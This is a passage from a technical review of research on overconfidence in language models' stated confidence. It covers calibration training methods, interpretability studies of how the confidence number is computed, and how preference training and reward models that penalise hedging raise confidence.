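Seo and colleagues conclude that this independence from the answer is a primary cause of overconfidence. It is a good explanation of why stated confidence does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones, but a weaker explanation of why confidence is so high. A model could ignore its answer completely and still be well calibrated if it stated how often it gets questions of that kind right, so something else must explain the high confidence.

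Their remedy, also called ADVICE, is a short course of further training. They took trivia questions that the model could answer and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the same model had produced, which gave between 1,000 and 2,000 examples per model. One part of the loss preserves the ability to answer. The other three act on the ratings, where μ is the mean confidence the model assigns to an answer:

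L(divergence) = max(0, 0.6 − JSD)

L(margin) = max(0, 1 − (μ_right − μ_wrong))

L(sum) = |1 − (μ_right + μ_wrong)|

The divergence term pushes the ratings of right and wrong answers apart, but it doesn't determine which are higher. The margin term pushes the right answer's rating above the wrong one's. The sum term stops the model from rating both answers high or both low.

In Gemma 2 9B, training lowered ECE on trivia from 0.219 to 0.062 and raised AUROC from 0.527 to 0.774. On MMLU, which the training did not include, ECE fell from 0.210 to 0.056 and AUROC rose from 0.501 to 0.659. On logic questions, ECE fell by more but AUROC improved less. In Llama 3.1 8B, ECE on these questions fell from 0.538 to 0.230, while AUROC rose only from 0.505 to 0.579. Accuracy barely changed in either model, and hiding the answer now lowered the ratings, as it should. Before this training, instructing Gemma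 to consider its answer left its ECE on trivia at 0.214.

The success of ADVICE's training doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. Seo and colleagues also tried ConfTuner, which trains the ratings on a form of the Brier score, with no term for dependence on the answer. On trivia, ConfTuner did about as well as ADVICE or better. ADVICE usually did better on the other two sets of questions, which is some evidence that contrasting two answers teaches a more general skill.

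### Rating the rivals

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) offers another explanation, which it calls suggestibility. When a model has little information about a subject, simply including a claim in the prompt makes the model more likely to accept it. A model that has no information about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

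Their method, DiNCo, uses this inconsistency to correct the number. The model invents several rival answers and rates each in a separate prompt, without seeing the others. Suppose that suggestibility multiplies the model's real degree of belief by some factor β, and that β is about the same for all answers to one question. The real beliefs in answers that exclude one another must add up to 1, so the stated confidences add up to β, and dividing by their sum recovers the belief:

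corrected confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the model's own answer and cᵢ is the confidence in rival i. A small separate model supplies the weight wᵢ, which is low if the rival repeats another one or doesn't really contradict the model's own answer. If the model's own answer gets 0.9 and three genuine rivals get 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the sum is 2.3 and the corrected confidence is 0.39. If there are only two rivals, at 0.05 each, the sum is 1 and the confidence stays at 0.9.

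To test the idea, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3 8B rate ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The ratings for a question often summed to more than 1, and the sum was higher on average when the model had answered wrongly, as suggestibility predicts. For some wrongly answered questions, however, the sum was close to zero.

The full method averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. With P(True) as the rating, it lowered Qwen3 8B's ECE on trivia from 0.240 to 0.097 and raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.879. Sampling as many as 100 answers without any rivals did not do as well. After the correction, almost all pairs of answers had different confidences, up from 67%.

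Having the model rate the rivals separately matters. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tried a prompt from Tian and colleagues in which the model lists several guesses and their probabilities at once. With that prompt, Qwen3 8B had an ECE of 0.341 and an AUROC of 0.604. In a single list, a model can make the probabilities add up by simple arithmetic while still giving its favourite a high probability.

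Most of these results concern P(True), and DiNCo helped less with stated confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.605 when DiNCo used its stated confidence. Counting how many of ten sampled answers agreed gave a worse ECE, 0.220, but a much better AUROC, 0.750. Including rival answers lowered the model's confidence without helping to find its errors. The formula suggests this happens because, if a model gives the same high number to each of k different answers, the division returns 1/k whatever the number was. The result is lower but doesn't indicate which answer is right. DiNCo needs ratings that differ between answers, and the tests by Seo and colleagues suggest that stated confidence often doesn't differ.

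### Reasons against one's own answer

Psychologists had already found that people become less overconfident when they think about why they might be wrong. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and neglect the rest. In their first experiment, volunteers answered ten two-choice questions normally and another ten after writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer. In the second, other volunteers chose an answer and then wrote only one or two reasons before stating their confidence.

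| Reasons written down | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| One supporting the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One contradicting it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

Writing a supporting reason changed nothing, presumably because people already had one in mind. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration on the psychologists' main measure, though the fall in average overconfidence was small enough to be chance. The lack of change from supporting reasons counts against extra effort as the explanation for the improvement. People found it hard to write contradicting reasons, and Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people asked to do so because they had mostly written supporting ones.

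In the first experiment, where the effect was larger, mean confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and the share of right answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9%. The rise in accuracy accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction in overconfidence, but it could be chance.

Volunteers in the first experiment had rated how strong each reason was. Koriat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between confidence and the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer. The correlation was zero for the first reason in favour of the rejected answer and −0.02 for the first reason against the chosen answer. Having to list contrary reasons made people less confident in general, but they didn't adjust their confidence to how strong those reasons were.

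Later work extended the method beyond quiz questions. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence on social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, asking people to consider the opposite possibility corrected their judgements more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that considering any plausible alternative works, because imagining one leads people to imagine others. A review by Axt and To (2024), *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, lists as one suggested reason for the effect that such exercises make people less certain.

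People and models both give too much credit to an answer once it counts as their own, and simply telling them to judge more carefully helps little. DiNCo's invented rival answers are much like the alternatives that Hirt and Markman asked people to consider. But the model rates each rival alone, without weighing it against its own answer, and a program does the division afterwards. People in the experiments changed their own judgement, and some may have changed their answer.

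The proposed causes differ as well. Koriat and colleagues blamed a one-sided search through memory, during or after the choice of an answer. The models in the ownership test had made no such search, because the researchers had written the answer for them, but they still rated it higher. None of the three model studies had a model write a reason for or against its answer before stating its confidence, which would be the closest equivalent of the human experiment. The likeness would be much stronger if a supporting reason left the stated confidence unchanged and a contradicting one lowered it mainly on wrong answers.

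## How the confidence number is produced inside the network

A model that answers wrongly and then writes "95" may have no information that its answer is doubtful, in which case fixing the problem would require the model to learn something new. Or it may have that information but fail to use it when it produces the number, in which case a better way of reading the network would be enough.

Researchers can look for this information in models whose weights are public. For each token in the text, the network keeps a state, which is a list of several thousand numbers, and updates it in every layer. In each update, attention heads copy information from the states of earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP block transforms the result. Attention heads can't copy from later tokens, so a token's state can't reflect anything later in the text. After the last layer, the final token's state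 determines the raw scores, or logits, that become probabilities for the next token.

### From the answer to the number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this one-way flow in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to test when the network computes its confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate its confidence in that answer with one of ten phrases. At the line break, the network has processed the answer but not the instructions. If it computes confidence only when asked for a rating, changing its internal state at the line break should hardly affect the rating.

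The researchers first tried steering, which is adding a fixed list of numbers to a state while the model runs. They averaged the states for 25 answers given the highest confidence and subtracted the average for 25 given the lowest. Adding a multiple of this difference at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. Steering worked best at layers 30 to 35 when applied at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating, and had no effect at the token right after the line break.

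They then replaced the answer's tokens with average values, and confidence fell to the lowest phrase. Putting back the original state at the line break, in a single layer, partly restored the confidence. In another test, they copied the line break's state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Copying the state in the opposite direction raised the rating.

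The researchers used a short prompt for a confidence rating from 0 to 9 and blocked certain tokens from drawing on others. Blocking the last token from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token. Blocking it from the line break after the answer changed up to 21%. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, and did so at earlier layers. The network thus seems to form a confidence estimate from the answer, store it at the line break, and retrieve it to produce the rating.

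Even so, each cut left most ratings unchanged. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the last token off from the line break had no effect, perhaps because the hundred or more tokens in between carried the same information. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage and retrieval as the main route but not the only one. They found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, however, erasing the state at the line break made no difference, possibly because the written reasoning held the information in many places.

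The stored state contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the state at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But a state that predicts the rating well may still be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. In the same data, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token log-probability, so the additional information did not make the rating better at finding errors.

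Gemma's confidence collapsed when the answer was removed. This seems to conflict with the test by Seo and colleagues, in which two smaller models stayed confident when filler tokens replaced the answer. Gemma may have processed the averaged values as an obviously unsuitable answer, and Kim and Kang's models also gave such answers low ratings.

Gemma used both ends of the scale fairly often in this experiment, and its expected calibration error was only 0.12. The results therefore explain how information about confidence passes through the network better than why models so often state high confidence.

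### A circuit that raises the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched two small tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the components that raise the confidence number after a wrong answer. Each model answered a question and then, in a second turn, rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the researchers copied the conversation and replaced only that answer with the true one.

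To measure the effect before the model writes anything, they compared the logits of high and low numbers:

logit difference = mean logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

If a number takes more than one token, only its first token counts. Subtracting the low numbers' logits matters because an intervention that merely damages the model could lower all the logits together. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the change in this measure after a swap correlated with the change in stated confidence (0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama).

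Replacing a model's wrong answer with the true one sometimes raised confidence and sometimes lowered it sharply. Zhao and colleagues used only the cases with a sharp drop to find their circuit. In a control test, substituting a different wrong answer lowered confidence about as much, so the drop had little to do with truth. Confidence was higher for the answer a model had chosen than for a substitute, which resembles the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. Because the search covered only wrong answers, the circuit may well raise confidence in right answers too.

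The search scored each connection between two components by multiplying how much the sender's output changed with the swap by how strongly the logit difference responded to the receiver's input. The 3,000 highest-scoring connections make up about 0.6% of all connections in Qwen and 0.4% in Llama. Removing them reduced the logit difference by 74% to 79% on PopQA and on a set of questions from Google searches. In Qwen on PopQA, for example, the difference fell from 10.05 to 2.13, so the model still favoured high numbers over low ones.

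In Qwen, nearly all the most important components were MLP blocks in the last third of the network. Eight of the top ten on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other question sets, and six to eight of the top ten stayed the same when the researchers reworded the request for confidence. In Llama, the components that mattered individually were two attention heads in the middle layers and several MLP blocks from the middle onwards. Llama's list also included some early blocks, but removing these one at a time had no effect.

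This circuit is largely separate from the one that retrieves the fact. In Qwen, the top ten components of the two circuits had only about three in common. Tracing the cases in which the true answer raised confidence revealed another circuit, whose top ten components included none of the first circuit's. A correct answer can therefore raise confidence in these models, but the components responsible compete with others that favour whatever the model has already said. Both models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show whether tuning created the circuit.

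### Whether steering improves discrimination

Zhao and colleagues then steered the top ten components. For each component, they calculated the average difference between its output in the original conversation and its output in the swapped one. They subtracted a fraction α of that average whenever the model rated an answer. The table shows the results on all PopQA questions, including those the model had answered correctly.

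| Strength α | Qwen ECE | Qwen Brier | Llama ECE | Llama Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.4 | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

ECE falls sharply, but steering subtracts the same amount for every question, so it adds no information about which answers are wrong. At best, it could reveal differences that the ceiling had hidden. The study doesn't report AUROC, but the Brier scores give some indication of whether this happened.

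At a steering strength of 0.8, Qwen's ECE and Brier score are both 0.170. A model that stated 0% for every answer and got 17% of them right would have the same scores. If Qwen's accuracy is 17%, stating 17% every time would give a Brier score of 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141. The best Brier score with steering was 0.130, only slightly better.

At a strength of 0.6, where Llama's ECE was lowest, its ratings look even more like a constant. A model that stated 20% for every answer, and got 20% right, would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.160. Llama's were 0.020 and 0.161. At 0.5 its ECE was higher but its Brier score was lower, which suggests that the ratings still carried some information about correctness and that stronger steering removed it. Most of the improvement in both models thus seems to come from lowering the average stated confidence. These figures don't show whether the gentler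 settings separated right from wrong answers any better than the unsteered models did.

Steering helped less on MMLU, where at best it lowered ECE from 0.281 to 0.188 in Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 in Llama. In all four settings tested, a standard rescaling of the stated numbers lowered ECE more than steering did. The steering results are more valuable as evidence that these components help set the level of confidence than as a calibration method. They also hold in one larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the circuit again lay in the middle and late MLP blocks and steering lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

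### Separate directions for correctness and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for an estimate of accuracy inside the network using a linear probe, a formula that predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in a state. They sampled 50 answers to each question from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and trained a probe to predict the share that were right, using only the state at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer. On new questions, the probe explained 55% of the variance in accuracy. A second probe, trained on a prompt that asked only for a confidence number, explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

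Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible states. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information but fails to read it out.

A cosine near zero between two probe directions is weaker evidence than it seems that the probes measure different things. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. Probes at right angles can also give matching readings. For example, if the first and second numbers in a state always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first will always match a probe that reads only the second, even though their cosine is zero.

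The result also depends on the prompt and the method. When Miao and Ungar instead computed each direction by subtracting the average state for low values from the average for high ones, the cosine was +0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and −0.63 with a prompt that asked for both a confidence and a solution. They attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning. But their published prompt tells the model to state its confidence before it solves the problem, and they recorded the states before it had written anything, so written reasoning can't have caused the reversal, though the reversal may be real.

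Their remedy uses the accuracy probe to set a target for each question, then steers the model until its average stated confidence matches that target. On mathematics problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B, both base models. Since the probe supplies the target, a program could report the probe's estimate directly, without steering the model. The result shows that the probe is useful and that the stated number is easy to move, but not that the model itself can use the estimate.

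The base model's direction for stated confidence also works in tuned models. Subtracting it lowered the average confidence stated by the tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 87.8% to 11.4%, and adding it raised the average to 95.8%. These experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

Two studies from Google DeepMind suggest that stated confidence reflects something other than correctness. Both had models answer questions and rate their confidence in the answers, then later let them decline to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. In all four, stated confidence helped to predict which questions the model would decline, even after accounting for token probabilities.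 But it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The models were not very accurate at declining the questions they would have got wrong. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. In Gemma, steering along a direction based on token probabilities reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0% between the strongest settings, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

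They interpret stated confidence as a separate evaluation of the answer, which might detect errors that the token probabilities miss. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this idea on eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. For each measure of confidence, he calculated

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

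In the models without reasoning, the median gap was 0.13 for confidence stated in phrases and 0.02 for token probabilities. In the reasoning models, the median gap for stated confidence was 0.16, and the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test.

Kumaran points out that stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were a genuine but rough estimate of correctness. If a model declined to answer whenever its stated confidence was below 80%, for example, that confidence would predict every decision perfectly. He therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict and tested what remained. If the remainder contained extra evidence about correctness, it should still separate right answers from wrong ones. Its median AUROC was 0.49 for correctness, no better than chance, and 0.64 for abstention.

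Both studies found that stated confidence predicts abstention better than its weak relation to correctness would suggest. They differ on what the additional signal is, and the second study's test is evidence against the signal detecting errors, at least in models that answer without reasoning. In reasoning models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven available comparisons, but token probabilities are a poorer measure in these models because the uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning. The prompts for the confidence rating and the abstention decision also showed the same question and answer, so anything in that text that influenced one could have influenced the other.

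In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the state just after the answer predicted whether the model would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.94, even though the model had not yet seen any option to decline. A probe for correctness at the same place reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions had a cosine of −0.01. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was independent of token probabilities changed how often the model declined. Kumaran could not repeat the steering test in Gemma 3 27B because that model's directions for stated confidence and token probabilities were too similar (cosine about 0.80).

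If the confidence number reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer, it would tend to be high, since the model has just given that answer. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model gives more confidence to its own choice than to a substitute, whether or not the substitute is true. But a model's readiness can vary while the number stays the same. On a set of hard science questions, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers, yet it later declined at least 6% of the questions. When it rated the same answers with phrases instead, the ratings helped predict which questions it would decline.

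Models therefore lack some information about their errors and leave some of what they have out of their stated confidence. Without reasoning, the four models' token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, while confidence stated in phrases reached only 0.53 to 0.65, so stated confidence left out some of the available information. But the correctness probe in Gemma 4 did no better than a combination of the model's stated confidence and token probabilities. Even if stated confidence reflected everything that probe could detect, many wrong answers to factual questions like these would still have high confidence.

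## What preference training does to confidence

A model's stated confidence omits some of the information in its probabilities, and it is also too high. The usual explanation for the overconfidence is that raters prefer confident answers, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and preference training then moves the assistant towards them. Researchers have tested each step, and the last is the least certain.

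### Raters and hedged answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets, which pair chosen texts with rejected ones. They looked for hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe") and emphatic wording ("I'm 100% certain"). Hedges were more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (5.02% against 4.47%), and emphatic wording was slightly more common in rejected texts too (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text, with neither kind of wording, 9% more often than emphatic text. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text.

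The researchers conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty. The bias is small. Every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so the percentages imply that raters chose about 47% of the hedged texts and 48% of the emphatic ones.

Raters may reject hedged answers partly because those answers are more often wrong. When Zhou and colleagues had nine assistants answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty in words, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. A rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore also reject hedged answers more often. Separating this effect from a bias against hedging would require showing raters the same answer with and without a hedge.

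A dislike of hedges could be enough to make an assistant sound confident, because readers take plain statements as confident. In another experiment, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an assistant's reply, and decided whether to rely on the assistant or look up the answer. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after an emphatic opening, and about as often after a plain one such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

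Psychologists have found a stronger preference for confidence when people judge human advisers. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, showed people the probability forecasts of two imaginary financial advisers. People tended to prefer the adviser with the more extreme forecasts and to think that adviser knew more, even though the adviser was overconfident. Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic. Their advisers gave numbers, but the preference data are mostly ordinary prose, so raters might favour "95%" over "70%" without favouring "I'm certain" over a plain answer.

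### What reward models have learned

Training fits a reward model's scores, written R, to raters' choices through the formula

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

If raters prefer plain answers to hedged ones 53% of the time, a reward model that matched them exactly would score plain answers about 0.12 higher. Zhou and colleagues found a far larger gap in an openly available reward model. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to raters preferring the plain one more than 99% of the time.

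The reward model may have exaggerated a slight preference, but an unfinished sentence is also unlike the full answers in its training data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using complete answers. It tested five reward models, including the one that led a public ranking at the time. Each model scored the same answer twice, once after "The answer is" and once after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

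The researchers argue that a good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a plainly stated wrong one. All five models tested did the opposite. Their accuracy in scoring the right answer above a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when only the right answer was hedged.

Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's internal state that separates hedged from plain answers, and removed it. Afterwards, the models scored the plain wording higher on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged wording higher where they had ranked them wrongly. So the reward models had some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a general penalty for hedging had kept it from showing in their scores.

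The main evidence on numerical confidence comes from Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers from a standard test for reward models and added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10. They then attached a random high confidence score (7 to 10) or a random low one (0 to 3) to each answer. When the two answers were identical except for their scores, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. When a bad answer had a high score and a good answer had a low one, the models preferred the bad answer much more often than they did without scores.

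Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models rarely contain requests for a confidence score or answers that state one. The bias towards high scores therefore probably did not come from raters comparing such scores. The reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps the wording of ordinary answers.

### How a small reward changes behaviour

If preference training fully succeeds in balancing the reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the result has an exact form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write as

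new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose a model hedges 30% of the time and gives the same answer plainly the other 70%. If the plain version earns one point more and β is 0.5, its weight grows by a factor of exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, and the new share of hedged answers is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 7.39) = 5.5%

A weaker penalty makes the shift much larger. The table shows the share of hedged answers after training, again starting from 30%. The smaller reward gap, 0.12, corresponds to raters who prefer plain answers only 53% of the time.

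| Advantage of the plain answer | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 25% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 0.002% | practically 0 |

So even a preference that raters hardly notice could, in principle, almost eliminate hedging. But training usually stops before it gets that far, and the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

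The same calculation shows how a uniform penalty on hedging can harm discrimination. Suppose a model hedges half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. If the hedge is its only sign of doubt, its AUROC is 0.70. After training with a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5, the model hedges 12% of its wrong answers and 1.5% of its right ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.55. The odds of a hedge are still nine times as high for a wrong answer as for a right one, so the model's probabilities contain as much information as before, but most of its wrong answers now appear without a hedge, just as its right ones do.

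### Stated confidence before and after

Leng and colleagues tested for this change by comparing two published models, one trained with RLHF and the other with DPO, to the versions from which their preference training had started. Each model answered common-sense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were more spread out before preference training and concentrated near the top of the scale afterwards.

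Zhou and colleagues found a similar change in wording. They compared three GPT-3 models from OpenAI, which they describe as a base model, a model after SFT and a model after RLHF. When prompted to express certainty, the first two used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF model used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same direction.

However, Leng and colleagues also ran preference training themselves, and their results fit the explanation less well. They started with a Llama 3 8B model that had gone through SFT but no preference training. In one run, none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model could score the stated confidence as well as the answer. The table averages the results over six tests in which the models answered without written reasoning.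 Mean confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which is correct if all the calibration error is overconfidence.

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 51.5% | 0.427 | 94.1% | 0.551 |
| After RLHF | 54.1% | 0.411 | 95.2% | 0.545 |
| After RLHF with requests for confidence | 53.8% | 0.459 | 99.7% | 0.506 |

The model already stated very high confidence before it was trained with a reward model, and ordinary RLHF added only about one point. In Llama, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of the twelve reported comparisons (six tests, each with and without written reasoning) because accuracy rose more than confidence, although the researchers write that RLHF made calibration worse. The changes in their other model, Mistral 7B, were mostly small.

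When the reward model could score the number, the result was about as complete a ceiling as one could have. On two of the six tests, the figures are those of a model that gives the top rating every time. A reward model's liking for high numbers can therefore remove what little variation is left in a model's stated confidence, but only if the training includes such numbers. (The researchers' own remedies, which reward high confidence only on good answers, did better.)

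Lamparth and colleagues tested the usual explanation further by training an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B with one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to be biased against hedging. By that explanation, the model's stated confidence should have risen, but after 600 steps it was the same as before the training.

Stated confidence did rise when the researchers penalised long answers by subtracting 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. Answers also became shorter, and accuracy on trivia fell. Confidence therefore wasn't already at its maximum when training without the penalty left it unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the rise as the model learning a new way to earn reward after the penalty closed off an old one. A simpler possibility is that the model dropped qualifications because they take up tokens. A ten-token hedge would lose 0.4 points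 under the milder penalty, which is a very strong incentive to leave it out given the researchers' β of 0.02.

### Token probabilities at each stage

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed models through the stages of training in more detail, but they measured token probabilities, not stated confidence. They asked the models 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Across five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

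The paper's most useful comparison uses Tülu 3, a model built from Llama 3.1 8B with a published version from each stage of training. Its answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so differences in length hardly affect the averages.

| Stage | Answers at 0.95 or more | Wrong among those | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 4% | 63 |
| After SFT | 14.4% | 8% | 258 |
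| After DPO | 24.1% | 12% | 621 |
| After RLVR | 28.5% | 13% | 852 |

A calibrated model should be wrong on no more than 5% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.95. The base model met this standard, but the model no longer did after SFT, before any preference training. Of the 789 additional confident errors, about a quarter appeared during SFT, almost half during DPO, and the rest during RLVR, in which no rater or reward model prefers one style to another. Preference training (DPO) was the largest contributor in this model family, but the other two stages together added more.

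A second family, built on Mistral 7B, is harder to interpret. It had 186 confident errors as a base model, 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. But its typical answers also grew from about three tokens to about ten and then to thirty or more, and a full sentence contains many words that the model could have chosen differently. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured the probabilities at the first token of the answer, which became more concentrated at every stage. For long answers, though, this may only show that the model had settled on a standard way to begin a sentence.

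The exact ratios in this study need caution because its tables disagree. In one table, Mistral 7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after tuning, while another implies that it rises from about 36% to about 48%. One table gives the ratio of 35.4 for Qwen3 8B, and another gives it for Llama 3 8B. Confident errors increased in every version of the figures, so the increase is much more certain than its size.

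The prompts also differed. The base models saw two solved examples before each question, while the tuned models received an instruction in their chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format, confident errors fell by between 47% and 83%, but the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many as the base models. They describe this prompt as identical to the one for base models, but the version they print lacks the two examples. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the networks from that of the prompts, though the missing examples seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

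### Why rewards concentrate probability

Token probabilities can become overconfident even if nobody has a bias against hedging. Suppose a model can narrow a certain kind of question down to two answers, A and B, and A is right 60% of the time. SFT on correct answers teaches the model to give A a probability of 60%, because the loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

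Suppose training gives each right answer one point. Answer A averages 0.6 points and B averages 0.4, so the model does best by always answering A. Its token-probability confidence then rises to 100%, while its accuracy is 60%. A penalty for drifting from the original model reduces this effect but does not prevent it. With a β of 0.1, the formula above raises the probability of A from 60% to 92%. In 2023, Tian and colleagues suggested a similar cause, that RLHF encourages a model to concentrate its probability on the preferred answers rather than match how often each answer occurs.

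Huang and colleagues add an argument specific to DPO. Its loss depends on the margin, meaning how much training has increased the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. A larger margin always lowers the loss, so longer training on the same pairs keeps pushing the margin up. When they ran DPO on Mistral 7B for ten passes over the data, confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, while accuracy fell by about four points. In Qwen3 8B, however, the margin did not show runaway growth. The argument also assumes that every pair has a single fixed label. If the data recorded that 70% of raters preferred one answer and 30% the other, the loss would be lowest at a finite margin.

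Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3 4B on the same data with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning and compared them on seven tasks. They measured confidence as either the probability of the chosen label or the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct.

| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
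| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was clearly best. The other two methods both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC, so the claim in the paper's summary that both degraded confidence goes too far. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The starting model had also been through reinforcement learning, so most of the damage to its confidence may have occurred before the experiment.

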